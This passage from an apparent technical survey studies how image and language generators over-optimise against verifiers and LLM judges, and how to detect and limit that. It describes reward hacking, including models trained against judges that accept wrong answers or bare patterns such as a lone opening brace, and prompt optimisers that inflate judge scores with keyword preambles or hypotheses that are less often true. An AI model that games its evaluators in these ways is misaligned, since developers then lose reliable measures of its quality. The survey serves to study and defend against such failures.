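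Kim and colleagues prove that the weighted particles approach p* as their number grows. In theory, extra computation therefore brings the search closer to a fixed target, whereas extra candidates in best-of-n keep moving the selected output towards the maximum score.

The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.5, with the aesthetic predictor or PickScore as the verifier and HPSv2, ImageReward and two measures of variety as evaluators. Methods that trained the generator reached high verifier scores but did badly on the evaluators. Existing gradient methods that guide a single picture as it forms had the opposite problem. The particle method did well on both the verifier and the evaluators. Without tempering, however, it also over-optimised the aesthetic score, and its ImageReward score was low even with 32 particles.

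The clearest numbers come from a test that allowed only 1,024 queries to the aesthetic predictor, which each method used to learn a substitute score. One method that trained the generator reached an aesthetic score of 6.88 and an ImageReward of −0.31, while the corresponding particle method reached 6.77 and 1.25. The small difference in aesthetic score can hardly explain such a large difference in ImageReward.

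The convergence proof probably does not explain this success. Kim and colleagues used four particles and an α of 0.005 in this test, so scoring 0.1 points higher multiplied a picture's weight in the target distribution by nearly 500 million. A sampler that matched this target would return almost only pictures with extreme scores, but the average score was 6.77, far below the 8.59 that Tang and colleagues reached with the same generator. The method may have avoided over-optimisation partly because it stopped well short of its target.

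Particle methods also work poorly when good outputs are rare. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that if the generator alone proposes the moves, most particles end up in low-scoring regions and a few receive nearly all the weight. Their remedy is a function that estimates, from an unfinished image, the average of exp(r/α) over the ways it could turn out. This lets the search identify promising particles earlier, but the function has to be trained.

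### What image generators learn from each score

Reinforcement learning repeatedly generates pictures, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with different scores and found that each left its own marks:

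- HPS led to vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. Other measures of quality began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector, led to simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism.
- ORM, a model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture fits its prompt, had a similar effect to the detector.

All three also produced structural errors, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

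Combining HPS with the detector made both scores improve more steadily, but the pictures remained over-saturated because training still favoured gains in HPS. The structural errors also remained, since neither score reliably penalises them.

Hong and colleagues confirmed this gap with 202 pairs of pictures, one sound and one with a visible error. HPS scored the sound picture higher in 53% of pairs, and the aesthetic predictor did so in 42%. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. ImageReward did best among the existing scores, at 68% when ties count as half.

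To fill the gap they built ArtifactReward from about 200 labelled pictures and the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They left the model's weights alone and improved only its instructions. The process started from a simple question about unrealistic artefacts, collected pictures that the model misjudged, had a language model analyse the mistakes and rewrite the question, and kept the best versions for the next round. One resulting prompt mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and excludes deliberate surrealism. The score is

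P("no") / ( P("yes") + P("no") )

where "no" means that the model finds no artefacts. It preferred the sound picture in 80% of pairs.

The table shows results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the images. The overall score is 70% consistency with the prompt, 20% realism and 10% aesthetics.

| Score used in training | Realism, 1B model | Overall, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Overall, 7B model |
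|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.359 | 0.475 | 0.451 |
| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.379 | 0.570 | 0.516 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.380 | 0.661 | 0.488 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.577 | 0.401 | 0.647 | 0.523 |

Training on HPS alone made the larger model worse overall but improved the smaller one, whose pictures were poor to begin with. The artefacts this training introduces therefore do not always outweigh the gains. ArtifactReward raised realism in every comparison, though it lowered the aesthetic rating when combined with HPS.

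### Weights, selection and prompts

Prompt revision helped Hong and colleagues build a better verifier, but it can also exploit one. Wahi compares three ways of optimising against a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising persistent text such as instructions, examples or stored memory. A reviewer can read a revised prompt and undo it. But one bad instruction affects every later answer, and capping the number of edits does not limit how much the outputs change, because a single line can change them drastically.

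The three could be ranked by how far they can move the outputs from the starting model's, but this distance only gives an upper limit on the change in the verifier's average error. If the error varies by at most M across outputs, a KL divergence of d can change the average by at most M·√(d/2). For best-of-16, d is up to 1.84 and the limit is 0.96·M, which is only slightly below M, the largest change possible at any distance.

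Wahi also shows that a small change in output probabilities can cause more overrating than a large one. The effect depends on whether the change shifts probability towards outputs that the verifier overrates. Suppose three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, and a verifier wrongly gives the second a score of 1 and correctly gives the others 0. Changing the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 gives a KL divergence of 0.280 and lowers the average overrating from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27 gives a KL divergence of only 0.013 but raises the average overrating to 0.40.

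A larger example has five outputs and two verifiers:

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score from verifier A | Score from verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Verifier A overrates the rare outputs d and e, and verifier B overrates the most common output, a. A single draw has an average quality of 0.309. Wahi represents flexible training by reward tilting, with α as low as 0.05, and prompting by a more restricted kind of tilting that can only shift probability a limited amount along a fixed scale from a to e.

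| Method at its strongest setting | True quality, verifier A | True quality, verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4,096 | 0.100 | 0.000 |
| Flexible training | 0.398 | 0.095 |
| Restricted prompting | 0.603 | 0.042 |

With verifier A, best-of-n first raises quality to 0.680 with eight candidates, but from 87 candidates on it does worse than a single draw. Quality under tilting peaks at 0.666, when α is about 1/6. The restriction on prompting helps here because it keeps the search from concentrating on e. With verifier B, the restriction gives no protection because the overrated output is already common, and best-of-n lowers quality to 0.179 with only two candidates.

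The strongest settings are arbitrary, so the figures can't be used to rank the three methods. Real prompts and training runs are also much less tidy than this example. It still shows that a developer needs to know where a verifier makes errors before deciding which method is safer.

### What carries over from training to search

A verifier's blind spots carry over to search if the generator makes the relevant mistakes often enough for the search to find them. The paired pictures from Hong and colleagues are in effect a best-of-2 test, in which a search using HPS as the verifier would have returned the faulty picture in 94 of the 202 pairs. Best-of-n may therefore fail to remove structural errors even when sound pictures are available. Combining scores does not remove their shared blind spots in search either.

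The speed and severity of the damage from training or gradient ascent do not predict how selection will behave. A collapse after 1,200 training steps does not correspond to any particular number of candidates, and best-of-n cannot drift to abnormal noise as gradient ascent can. Searches that select at every step, such as the one that applied CLIPScore after each of 256 tokens, are more similar to training.

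Remedies for over-optimisation only partly carry over between methods. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a KL penalty did not prevent over-optimisation when the generator was trained through the verifier's gradient. They attribute this to training, which tends to settle on a few high-probability regions of p* and miss the rest. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it does not train the generator, although it can still lose variety through the verifier's preferences. Optimisation strength is also easier to adjust in a search. A developer can evaluate every n from one stored pool of candidates, whereas comparing penalties usually means training the generator several times. *DeRaDiff* reduces the need for retraining by imitating other penalty strengths during sampling, after a single training run.

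Best-of-n also starts afresh with each prompt, so its mistakes do not accumulate unless someone stores the results and reuses them. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) describes a method that deliberately reuses results, using search to collect high-scoring samples and then training the generator on them. The generator can then reproduce the good samples with less computation, but it also learns to reproduce any that the verifier overrated. A later best-of-n search would start from the altered generator, and the usual limit on KL divergence would apply only to the distance from that generator, not from the original.

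## Checking optimised outputs with other metrics, LLM judges and people

A separate evaluator is most useful for checking optimised outputs when it was trained on different data from the verifier, comes from a different model family, uses different criteria, and was not used in the search or its tuning.

### What makes an evaluator independent

Models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, so translation metrics could agree on gains that people did not see. *DreamSync* (2023) took an early precaution against this. It trained an image generator using feedback from BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, then evaluated the results on one benchmark with a different question-answering model, PaLI, and human raters. On another benchmark it used BLIP-2 again, so that result is weaker evidence.

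Checking outputs with a different model is not enough if it applies the same criteria. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, trained image generators with the help of a critic, a model that finds the mistake in a picture and writes a fuller prompt to correct it. In one test, they told the critic to add warm sunset light to every new prompt. With two existing training methods, the share of sunset pictures from one generator rose from 2.2% to over 80%, while the pictures' fit to their prompts barely improved or got worse. The benchmark's questions covered objects, numbers, attributes and relations, so a judge from any model family would have missed the sunsets if it had used only those questions. Li and colleagues measured them by using a second judge to check the lighting.

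An evaluator also loses its independence when developers use it to choose settings. A developer who tries 20 versions of a search and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest has run a best-of-20 search with the evaluator as verifier. The same problem arises when developers tune the evaluator itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an LLM judge of code quality. After developers tuned it on 15 code directories, the judge matched the reference score exactly for 80% of them, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. Those percentages imply 12 of the 15 and 28 of the 54, so the judge matched the score for only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the gap may come from the labels, because engineers scored the 15 directories and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

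### Why agreement on ordinary outputs can mislead

Developers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with people's on ordinary outputs, but a search returns unusual ones. A judge with the defect described earlier, whose highest-scoring 5% of outputs are worthless, could agree with people about the other 95%. But it would agree with them about only 44% of the outputs that best-of-16 selects, and 4% of those that best-of-64 selects.

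A second judge may not expose the problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

J = true quality + B + ε

where ε is random noise and B is the judge's bias, for example towards long answers or answers that vouch for their own correctness. The paper defines reward hacking as a rise in the average of B during training. In a search, the number of candidates takes the place of training time. On ordinary outputs B may vary so little that the judge ranks them much as people would, while selection still favours the few outputs with a large B. If two judges have the same bias, B cancels when their scores are subtracted, so the average gap between them stays at zero even as both overrate the outputs more and more.

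*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes checking training runs by having two judges grade the same responses every 20 steps. One judge supplies the reward, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. The check tracks the gap between their scores and the share of criteria that the first judge marks as met but the second rejects. A growing gap is useful evidence of over-optimisation, but a small gap could mean either that the outputs are good or that the judges share a bias.

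Some calibration tests can't detect a judge's bias. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) had an LLM judge rate two ordinary responses from the same model to each of 220 prompts. The average difference was −0.05 on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.08. This comparison measures noise and can reveal faults in an experiment. But as Kaplan points out, both responses come from the same distribution, so the expected difference is zero for any judge, however biased. A judge biased towards long answers would pass this test and then overrate the outputs of any search that favours length.

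### Searches that target a judge

In two studies from 2026, an optimiser revised prompts to raise an LLM judge's scores. Neither study changed any model's weights, so both are closer to search than to training.

Wahi describes a system that reviewed contract clauses and explained their defects. A judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's and gave a lot of weight to certain keywords. The optimiser, another language model, rewrote the system's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those keywords. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at identifying defects.

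This is a field report with rough figures. The suites scored this way had at most 19 cases. With so few cases, 23.1% and 80.0% can't be shares of the same total, so the two rates probably cover different sets. Wahi also gives no figures for defect detection. The report clearly shows how such a failure can happen, but not how large the effect usually is.

Rewriting the judge's instructions did little to help. In the code-quality work, Wahi tried four revisions of the judge's prompt, including stricter definitions and a verification step, and none raised agreement above the original 46.3%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%, a gain of only three directories out of 54. In an earlier attempt, the optimiser replaced the judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder, the judge stopped returning valid ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for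 everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings. The error improved even though a judge that rates everything 3 is useless for choosing between candidates.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, could measure true quality exactly because their language models proposed hypotheses about two machine-learning benchmarks, NAS-Bench-201 and HPOBench, whose results are already in complete tables. A typical hypothesis is that one change to a neural network helps more when another component has a certain setting, and the tables show whether that is true. An optimiser revised the procedure for generating hypotheses, including its prompts, roles and rule for choosing among drafts. It kept the version that a Claude Opus judge scored highest,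 based on ratings from 1 to 10 for novelty and for quality.

Yang and Shi then ran the winning procedure 24 times with each of three generators on each benchmark, and compared it with simply asking for ten hypotheses. They had preregistered the main predictions. The last three columns of the table show how the judges' ratings changed when the judge-optimised procedure replaced the simple request. The Opus ratings come from a later repeat of the judging.

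| Benchmark and generator | True claims, simple request | True claims, judge-optimised | Opus judge, total | GPT judge, novelty | GPT judge, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet | 79% | 43% | +0.67 | +0.83 | −0.79 |
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus | 87% | 28% | +0.62 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| NAS-Bench-201, GPT | 69% | 26% | +0.67 | +1.08 | −0.75 |
| HPOBench, Sonnet | 82% | 43% | +1.42 | +0.88 | −0.58 |
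| HPOBench, Opus | 90% | 42% | +1.92 | +0.88 | −0.54 |
| HPOBench, GPT | 89% | 35% | +0.46 | +0.88 | −0.54 |

The share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%, while the Opus judge's ratings rose. The GPT judge, which was not used in the optimisation, rated quality lower in all six cases but novelty higher, so its total stayed level or rose by up to 0.33 points. The total alone would not have revealed the harm.

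The optimised procedure banned two kinds of hypothesis because experts would supposedly find them obvious, and these were the kinds most often true. The ban can't fully explain why fewer of the optimised hypotheses were true, because on HPOBench the remaining kind was true 35% to 43% of the time under the optimised procedure, compared with 80% to 96% under the simple request. The Opus judge still preferred the optimised set in four of the six cases after Yang and Shi removed the one-sentence explanation from each hypothesis, so persuasive writing was not the main cause of its preference. These results come from one procedure produced by one optimiser run, and other searches against a judge could turn out better or worse.

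### Judge strength in training experiments

Three other studies from 2026 used reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights. They measure how a generator adapts to a judge over many steps, and their rates of exploitation do not apply to best-of-n.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on the GSM8K school mathematics problems, with an LLM judge as the only source of reward. The judge received the problem and the model's solution, but not the correct answer. The table gives results for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters and three Qwen2.5 judges. The false positive rates use a fixed threshold, at which each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

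| Judge's parameters | False positive rate before training | False positive rate late in training | Accuracy on new problems, before → after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

The stronger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but even the best of the three ended up accepting almost half of them, and accuracy did not improve. Some of the accepted errors were simple. In one, a larger generator correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Size alone was a poor guide to a judge's strength, because judges from different families with 7 or 8 billion parameters varied widely in how often they accepted wrong answers.

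Wang also trained both generators with correct answers as the reward. The larger one gained 5.4 percentage points, so the judge probably caused its lack of progress in the main experiment. The smaller one, shown in the table, had no clear gain. Its flat accuracy under the 7-billion-parameter judge may therefore reflect the short training run rather than the judge, but a short run can't explain the sharp falls under the weaker judges.

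Choosing a judge by its accuracy on ordinary answers can even favour the one that is easier to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that compare an answer with the correct one. Some accept a response that consists only of an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Of two related judges, the one with an accuracy of 0.979 on ordinary answers was exploited in all three training runs on hard problems, while the one with an accuracy of 0.933 was exploited in only one of three.

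Lyu and colleagues found that a pattern's "exposure" predicted exploitation. Exposure is how often the generator produces the pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it (the false positive rate). In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the generator first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, but in only six was this also the pattern with the highest false positive rate. The researchers had added the patterns to the generator's earlier training data to make them common enough to study. Without this, the generator produced one of the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses.

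Exposure also matters in search. At that natural rate, and if all problems were alike, a pool of 100 candidates would contain such a response about 1% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 about 10%. A flaw that looks alarming when the judge is tested may therefore hardly matter in a small search, because the generator almost never produces a response that triggers it. Training can make such responses common, whereas best-of-n does not change the generator.

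### Three judges with and without a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and one LLM judge determined the reward by deciding which criteria the answer met. They then checked the answers with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training.

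Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only criteria that the training judge has newly marked as met since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. It is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

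Because the measure requires unanimous rejection, it misses any error that even one panel member accepts. A panel adds less when its members make the same mistakes. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only 0.1%, but if their mistakes are identical, all three will accept the same 10%. Mahmoud and colleagues found signs of shared weaknesses among the training judges. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or only touched on the right topic. The panel may have some of these weaknesses too.

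The same three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The model had been trained with the stronger training judge, so that judge's mistakes were not the main cause of the reversal. Over 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or things to leave out. Training made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. A developer who checked them using the original rubric and judges from three model families would have seen a large improvement.

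Mahmoud and colleagues did not have people make these overall comparisons. However, LLM judges are often said to favour long answers, and here they did the opposite, which makes the result without the rubric more believable.

### Benchmarks that fall behind the generators

An automatic benchmark can become less accurate as generators change, even if no one optimises against it. This happened to GenEval, the main benchmark in the retry experiments on image systems. *GenEval* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, tested it against 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 images. The benchmark matched human judgement on 83% of the images, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous.

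*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer generators. Three people judged each image, giving more than 23,000 annotations in total. The table shows the percentage of images generated from the original prompts that fit the prompt according to GenEval and according to people.

| Generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
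| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were slightly too high for the oldest generator and almost 18 points too low for the newest. They also placed Gemini below Qwen-Image and Bagel, although people rated Gemini highest. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. One cause is that GenEval's object detector was trained on ordinary photographs. Another is that its position rule limits how much two objects may overlap, so a correct picture of a suitcase under a table tends to fail.

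Drift is the opposite of score inflation, since the benchmark scores good pictures too low, but it can still distort a test of search. If GenEval rejects many correct pictures, a search can raise its score by choosing the correct pictures that the detector recognises. For Gemini, this alone could account for up to about 18 points of improvement. Retrying raised Z-Image-Turbo's score by 8 points, which is well within that range. However, Kamath and colleagues did not test Z-Image-Turbo, and a comparison within one generator cancels any part of the error that stays the same before and after selection.

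In their replacement, GenEval 2, a model that reads images answers one question for each requirement in the prompt. The prompt's score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right answers. One missing object therefore lowers the score much more than it would with an ordinary average. With four requirements at 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.73 but the geometric mean is 0.46. This score was slightly better than VQAScore at separating pictures that people accepted from those they rejected, at 94.5 against 92.4 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

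Newer judges also drift. Kamath and colleagues tested VQAScore with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each model's scores matched human judgements well for generators older than the model and less well for newer ones. Asking about each requirement separately reduced the problem, though they expect drift could still appear over a longer period. GenEval 2 also scored high from the start, giving Gemini 44.6 for whole prompts, while people found every requirement met in 31.0% of cases. A score based on probabilities doesn't have to equal a pass rate, but the gap is a reason to use GenEval 2 for ranking pictures rather than estimating how many are correct.

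Other image evaluators also have weaknesses. *DynEval* (2026), which introduces a competing evaluator, shows examples in which EvalMuse, trained on 40,000 human ratings, has trouble with counting and negation. An evaluator needs both to judge an image of a plate "without a banana but with two apples". The examples do not show how common these failures are.

### A checking procedure

No single evaluator covers all these problems, so a careful check combines several:

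1. Choose the verifiers, evaluators and test prompts before the search, and keep the test prompts out of all tuning. Include some prompts with answers that a program or a table can check, as Yang and Shi recommend.
2. Build a grid with one row per verifier and one column per evaluator, as in the Flash-BoN tests.
3. Fill in the grid at several budgets, such as 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 candidates from one stored pool per prompt.
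4. Look at the highest-scoring outputs next to randomly chosen ones, and note any feature that keeps recurring. Then count that feature across the whole test.
5. Measure variety among the results of repeated searches for the same prompt, for example by the average distance between their representations in an image or text model.
6. Have people compare outputs from different budgets without knowing which is which.

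The grid is easier to read if each entry is the change in score divided by the evaluator's standard deviation across single draws, which avoids percentages that depend on an arbitrary zero. Entries where the verifier evaluates its own choices will nearly always be the largest, even when the search works well. In the earlier Gaussian example, the verifier's own score rose twice as much as that of an equally accurate evaluator with independent errors, even though quality was improving. An independent evaluator's score that rises up to 16 candidates and then falls is much stronger evidence of over-optimisation than a large rise in the verifier's own score.

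Results for easy and hard prompts should be reported separately. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, and an average over all prompts in a search can also hide a decline on those where correct outputs are rare. The inspection in step 4 matters because the grid covers only the properties someone chose to measure. For example, scores for counting and colour would not reveal that too many images contain sunsets.

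Kamath and colleagues offer a good model for the human comparison. They asked raters separately whether a picture fitted its prompt and whether its objects were well formed, so that raters would not mark down an accurate picture for being ugly. For long prompts, they gave raters a checklist with one box per requirement. A blind comparison should also put the two outputs in random order.

### How many human comparisons are enough

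Suppose that people compare the output of best-of-256 with that of best-of-16 on 200 different prompts, with one judgement per prompt. If p is the share of comparisons that best-of-256 wins and N is the number of judgements, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/N )

For p near 0.5 and N = 200, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/200) = 0.069, or about ±7 percentage points. A win rate of 45% would have an interval from 38% to 52%, consistent with either a clear decline or a slight gain. To show a decline, the larger search would have to win less than about 43% of the time. A margin of ±5 points requires about 400 judgements, and ±3 points requires over 1,000. An 80% chance of detecting a decline when the true win rate is 45% requires nearly 800 judgements.

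These figures assume independent judgements. Four people rating the same 50 pairs also give 200 judgements, but their judgements of each pair will be correlated. If the correlation between two raters on the same pair is 0.5, the 200 judgements carry as much information as 80 independent ones, and the margin grows to ±11 points. With a fixed number of judgements, more prompts are usually better than more raters per prompt.

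A plateau is harder to establish than a decline, because a result close to 50% may only mean that the test was too small. To address this, Kaplan chooses the smallest difference that matters in advance, and treats two systems as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. With 200 judgements, this interval extends almost 6 points either side of the win rate, so even an exact 50–50 split would not show that two search budgets are equivalent to within 5 points.

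## Softer selection, stopping rules and combined verifiers

If human comparisons show that quality starts to fall at 64 candidates, the simplest remedy is to generate fewer. A developer can also keep the large pool and rely less on the top score, or improve the scoring. Each remedy helps with a particular kind of verifier error and does little about other kinds.

### Picking the winner by lottery

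Soft best-of-n draws and scores n candidates as usual, then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. A candidate with score r_i wins with probability

exp(λ·r_i) / Σ exp(λ·r_j)

where the sum runs over all n candidates. When λ is 0, every candidate has the same chance, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Aminian and colleagues derive the formula from a trade-off. These probabilities maximise the expected score plus 1/λ times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread.

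Suppose the verifier badly overrates one of four candidates and scores the others correctly:

| Candidate | Score | True quality | Chance of winning, λ = 2 | Chance of winning, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0 | 38% | 80% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 33% | 20% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 18% | under 0.1% |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 10% | under 0.1% |

Best-of-4 returns A, which is worthless. Soft selection gives an average quality of 0.44 with λ = 2 and 0.18 with λ = 20. If A had deserved its score, best-of-4 would have given 0.97, and soft selection 0.81 and 0.96 respectively. Softening therefore reduces the loss when the top-scoring candidate is overrated, but lowers quality whenever the verifier is right. It can't identify the overrated candidate, and even with λ = 2 the result here is no better than a random choice, which averages 0.45.

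Aminian and colleagues tested this trade-off with up to 256 responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, treating an LLM judge's assessment of harmlessness as true quality. With a weak reward model as verifier, best-of-n got worse in large pools, and softer selection reduced the decline. The differences were small, however, as all the results with that verifier lay within a few hundredths of 0.5 on a normalised scale. In their theory, best-of-n has a better guarantee than softer selection when the verifier has no errors.

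### Randomising the number of candidates

As the pool grows, soft best-of-n approaches the reward-tilted distribution, with λ equal to 1/α. Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced, gets close to the same distribution with one setting instead of two. It draws a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many candidates. The average number of candidates is μ + 1, and the winner's density at percentile u is

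(μu + 1)·e^(μ(u−1))

When the scores are percentiles and both methods reach the same average score, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson exceeds that of exact tilting by at most 0.007. A developer can therefore approximate many strengths of tilting without training a model for each. But best-of-Poisson returns the highest-scoring sample from each pool, so it does not correct the verifier's errors, and quality can fall as μ grows, as it does with n.

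### Finding the stopping point

HedgeTune, also from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the hacking threshold, the setting at which true quality peaks. For best-of-n it works as follows:

1. Collect responses and score each one twice, with the verifier and with a measure accepted as true quality.
2. Convert the verifier's scores to percentiles, u.
3. For a trial value of n, multiply each response's true quality by n·u^(n−1)·(1/n + log u) and average the results. This estimates the slope of V(n), the rate at which average quality changes as n grows.
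4. Adjust n with a standard root-finding method until the slope is zero, then round to the nearest whole number.

The factor 1/n + log u is positive only when the percentile u is above e^(−1/n). At n = 64, that is the top 1.6% of responses. Drawing more than 64 candidates shifts probability towards those responses, so it helps only if they are better on average than the winners they replace.

The calculation for best-of-Poisson is the same but uses a different density. For soft best-of-n, the calculation searches for the λ at which true quality and the verifier's percentile no longer vary together among the likely winners. Khalaf and colleagues note that their guarantee of at most one turning point does not cover soft best-of-n, and that simple estimates for this method are numerically unstable.

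A slope of zero can also mark a trough. In the earlier example with two turning points, a root-finder could return the trough at about 45 candidates. Plotting the whole curve avoids this error and needs no further labels.

Collecting those labels takes the most effort. Khalaf and colleagues describe it as a one-time calibration and suggest using an LLM judge or a larger reward model, but that model's mistakes would then affect the stopping point. The labels also have to cover the part of the ranking where the verifier fails. If only the top 0.1% of outputs are worthless, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 randomly chosen responses contain none of them, and the estimated curve would then never turn down. Labelling the 100 highest-scoring responses out of 100,000 would cover that region with a tenth of the labels, but requires generating far more responses.

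Khalaf and colleagues tested the methods using scores from a gold reward model, AlpacaRM, as the measure of true quality. A 1.4-billion-parameter generator had written 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained 44-million-parameter verifiers on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 preference pairs, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, and repeated each training run four times. Each verifier then scored all the responses to 800 prompts. In the runs where quality rose and then fell, a tuned n or μ stopped at the peak, and soft best-of-n with a tuned λ reached the peak without the later decline. For verifiers whose scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the verifier.

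They also tested a verifier with a known defect. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and used one reward model's scores as true quality. The verifier used the same scores but reversed the order within the top 5%. They counted a selection as a success if its true score was at least 10% above that of a random response. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ did about 10% better than best-of-n with the same pool. A developer who had found the best λ could also have found the best n, so this figure overstates the advantage of softening over stopping earlier.

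### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues propose a method that limits how much selection can favour any one output, however large the pool is. It has a strength parameter, β, and works as follows:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight (score − c)/β, or 0 if its score is below the cut-off c. Choose c so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through the candidates in turn, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

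If the scores are percentiles and β is 0.02, the cut-off is 0.8 and the largest weight is 10. Outputs below the 80th percentile are never selected, and the highest-scoring output is ten times as likely as in a single draw. With best-of-n, that factor is n, so it grows with the number of candidates.

The four methods can be compared directly on the example in which the highest-scoring 5% of outputs are worthless. In the last column, every method is set so that the highest-scoring output is 50 times as likely as in a single draw.

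| Method | Best setting | Average quality | Average quality at 50-fold strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Best-of-Poisson | 4.5 candidates on average | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Soft best-of-n, unlimited pool | λ = 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Pessimistic selection, unlimited pool | β = 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

The methods perform similarly when tuned, and all fail at the wrong strength. Pessimistic selection does worst at 50-fold strength because it then accepts only outputs from the top 4%, all of which are worthless. Its advantage is that its strength does not depend on pool size, so once β is fixed, adding candidates only brings the result closer to a fixed limit.

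Huang and colleagues' guarantee depends on the verifier's mean squared error, ε², and on coverage, C, which measures how readily the generator produces the outputs of an ideal method. If the ideal method always returns one answer, and the generator gives that answer a quarter of the time, C is 4. Ignoring constants, the shortfall in true quality is at most

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting β to ε/√C balances them and leaves a shortfall of about ε·√C, which no method can improve on in general. Best-of-n can't match this guarantee for any n. In practice, ε and C are unknown, so developers have to tune β on outputs of known quality. The guarantee also allows quality to fall from an early peak as N grows, as long as it stays above the minimum the guarantee sets.

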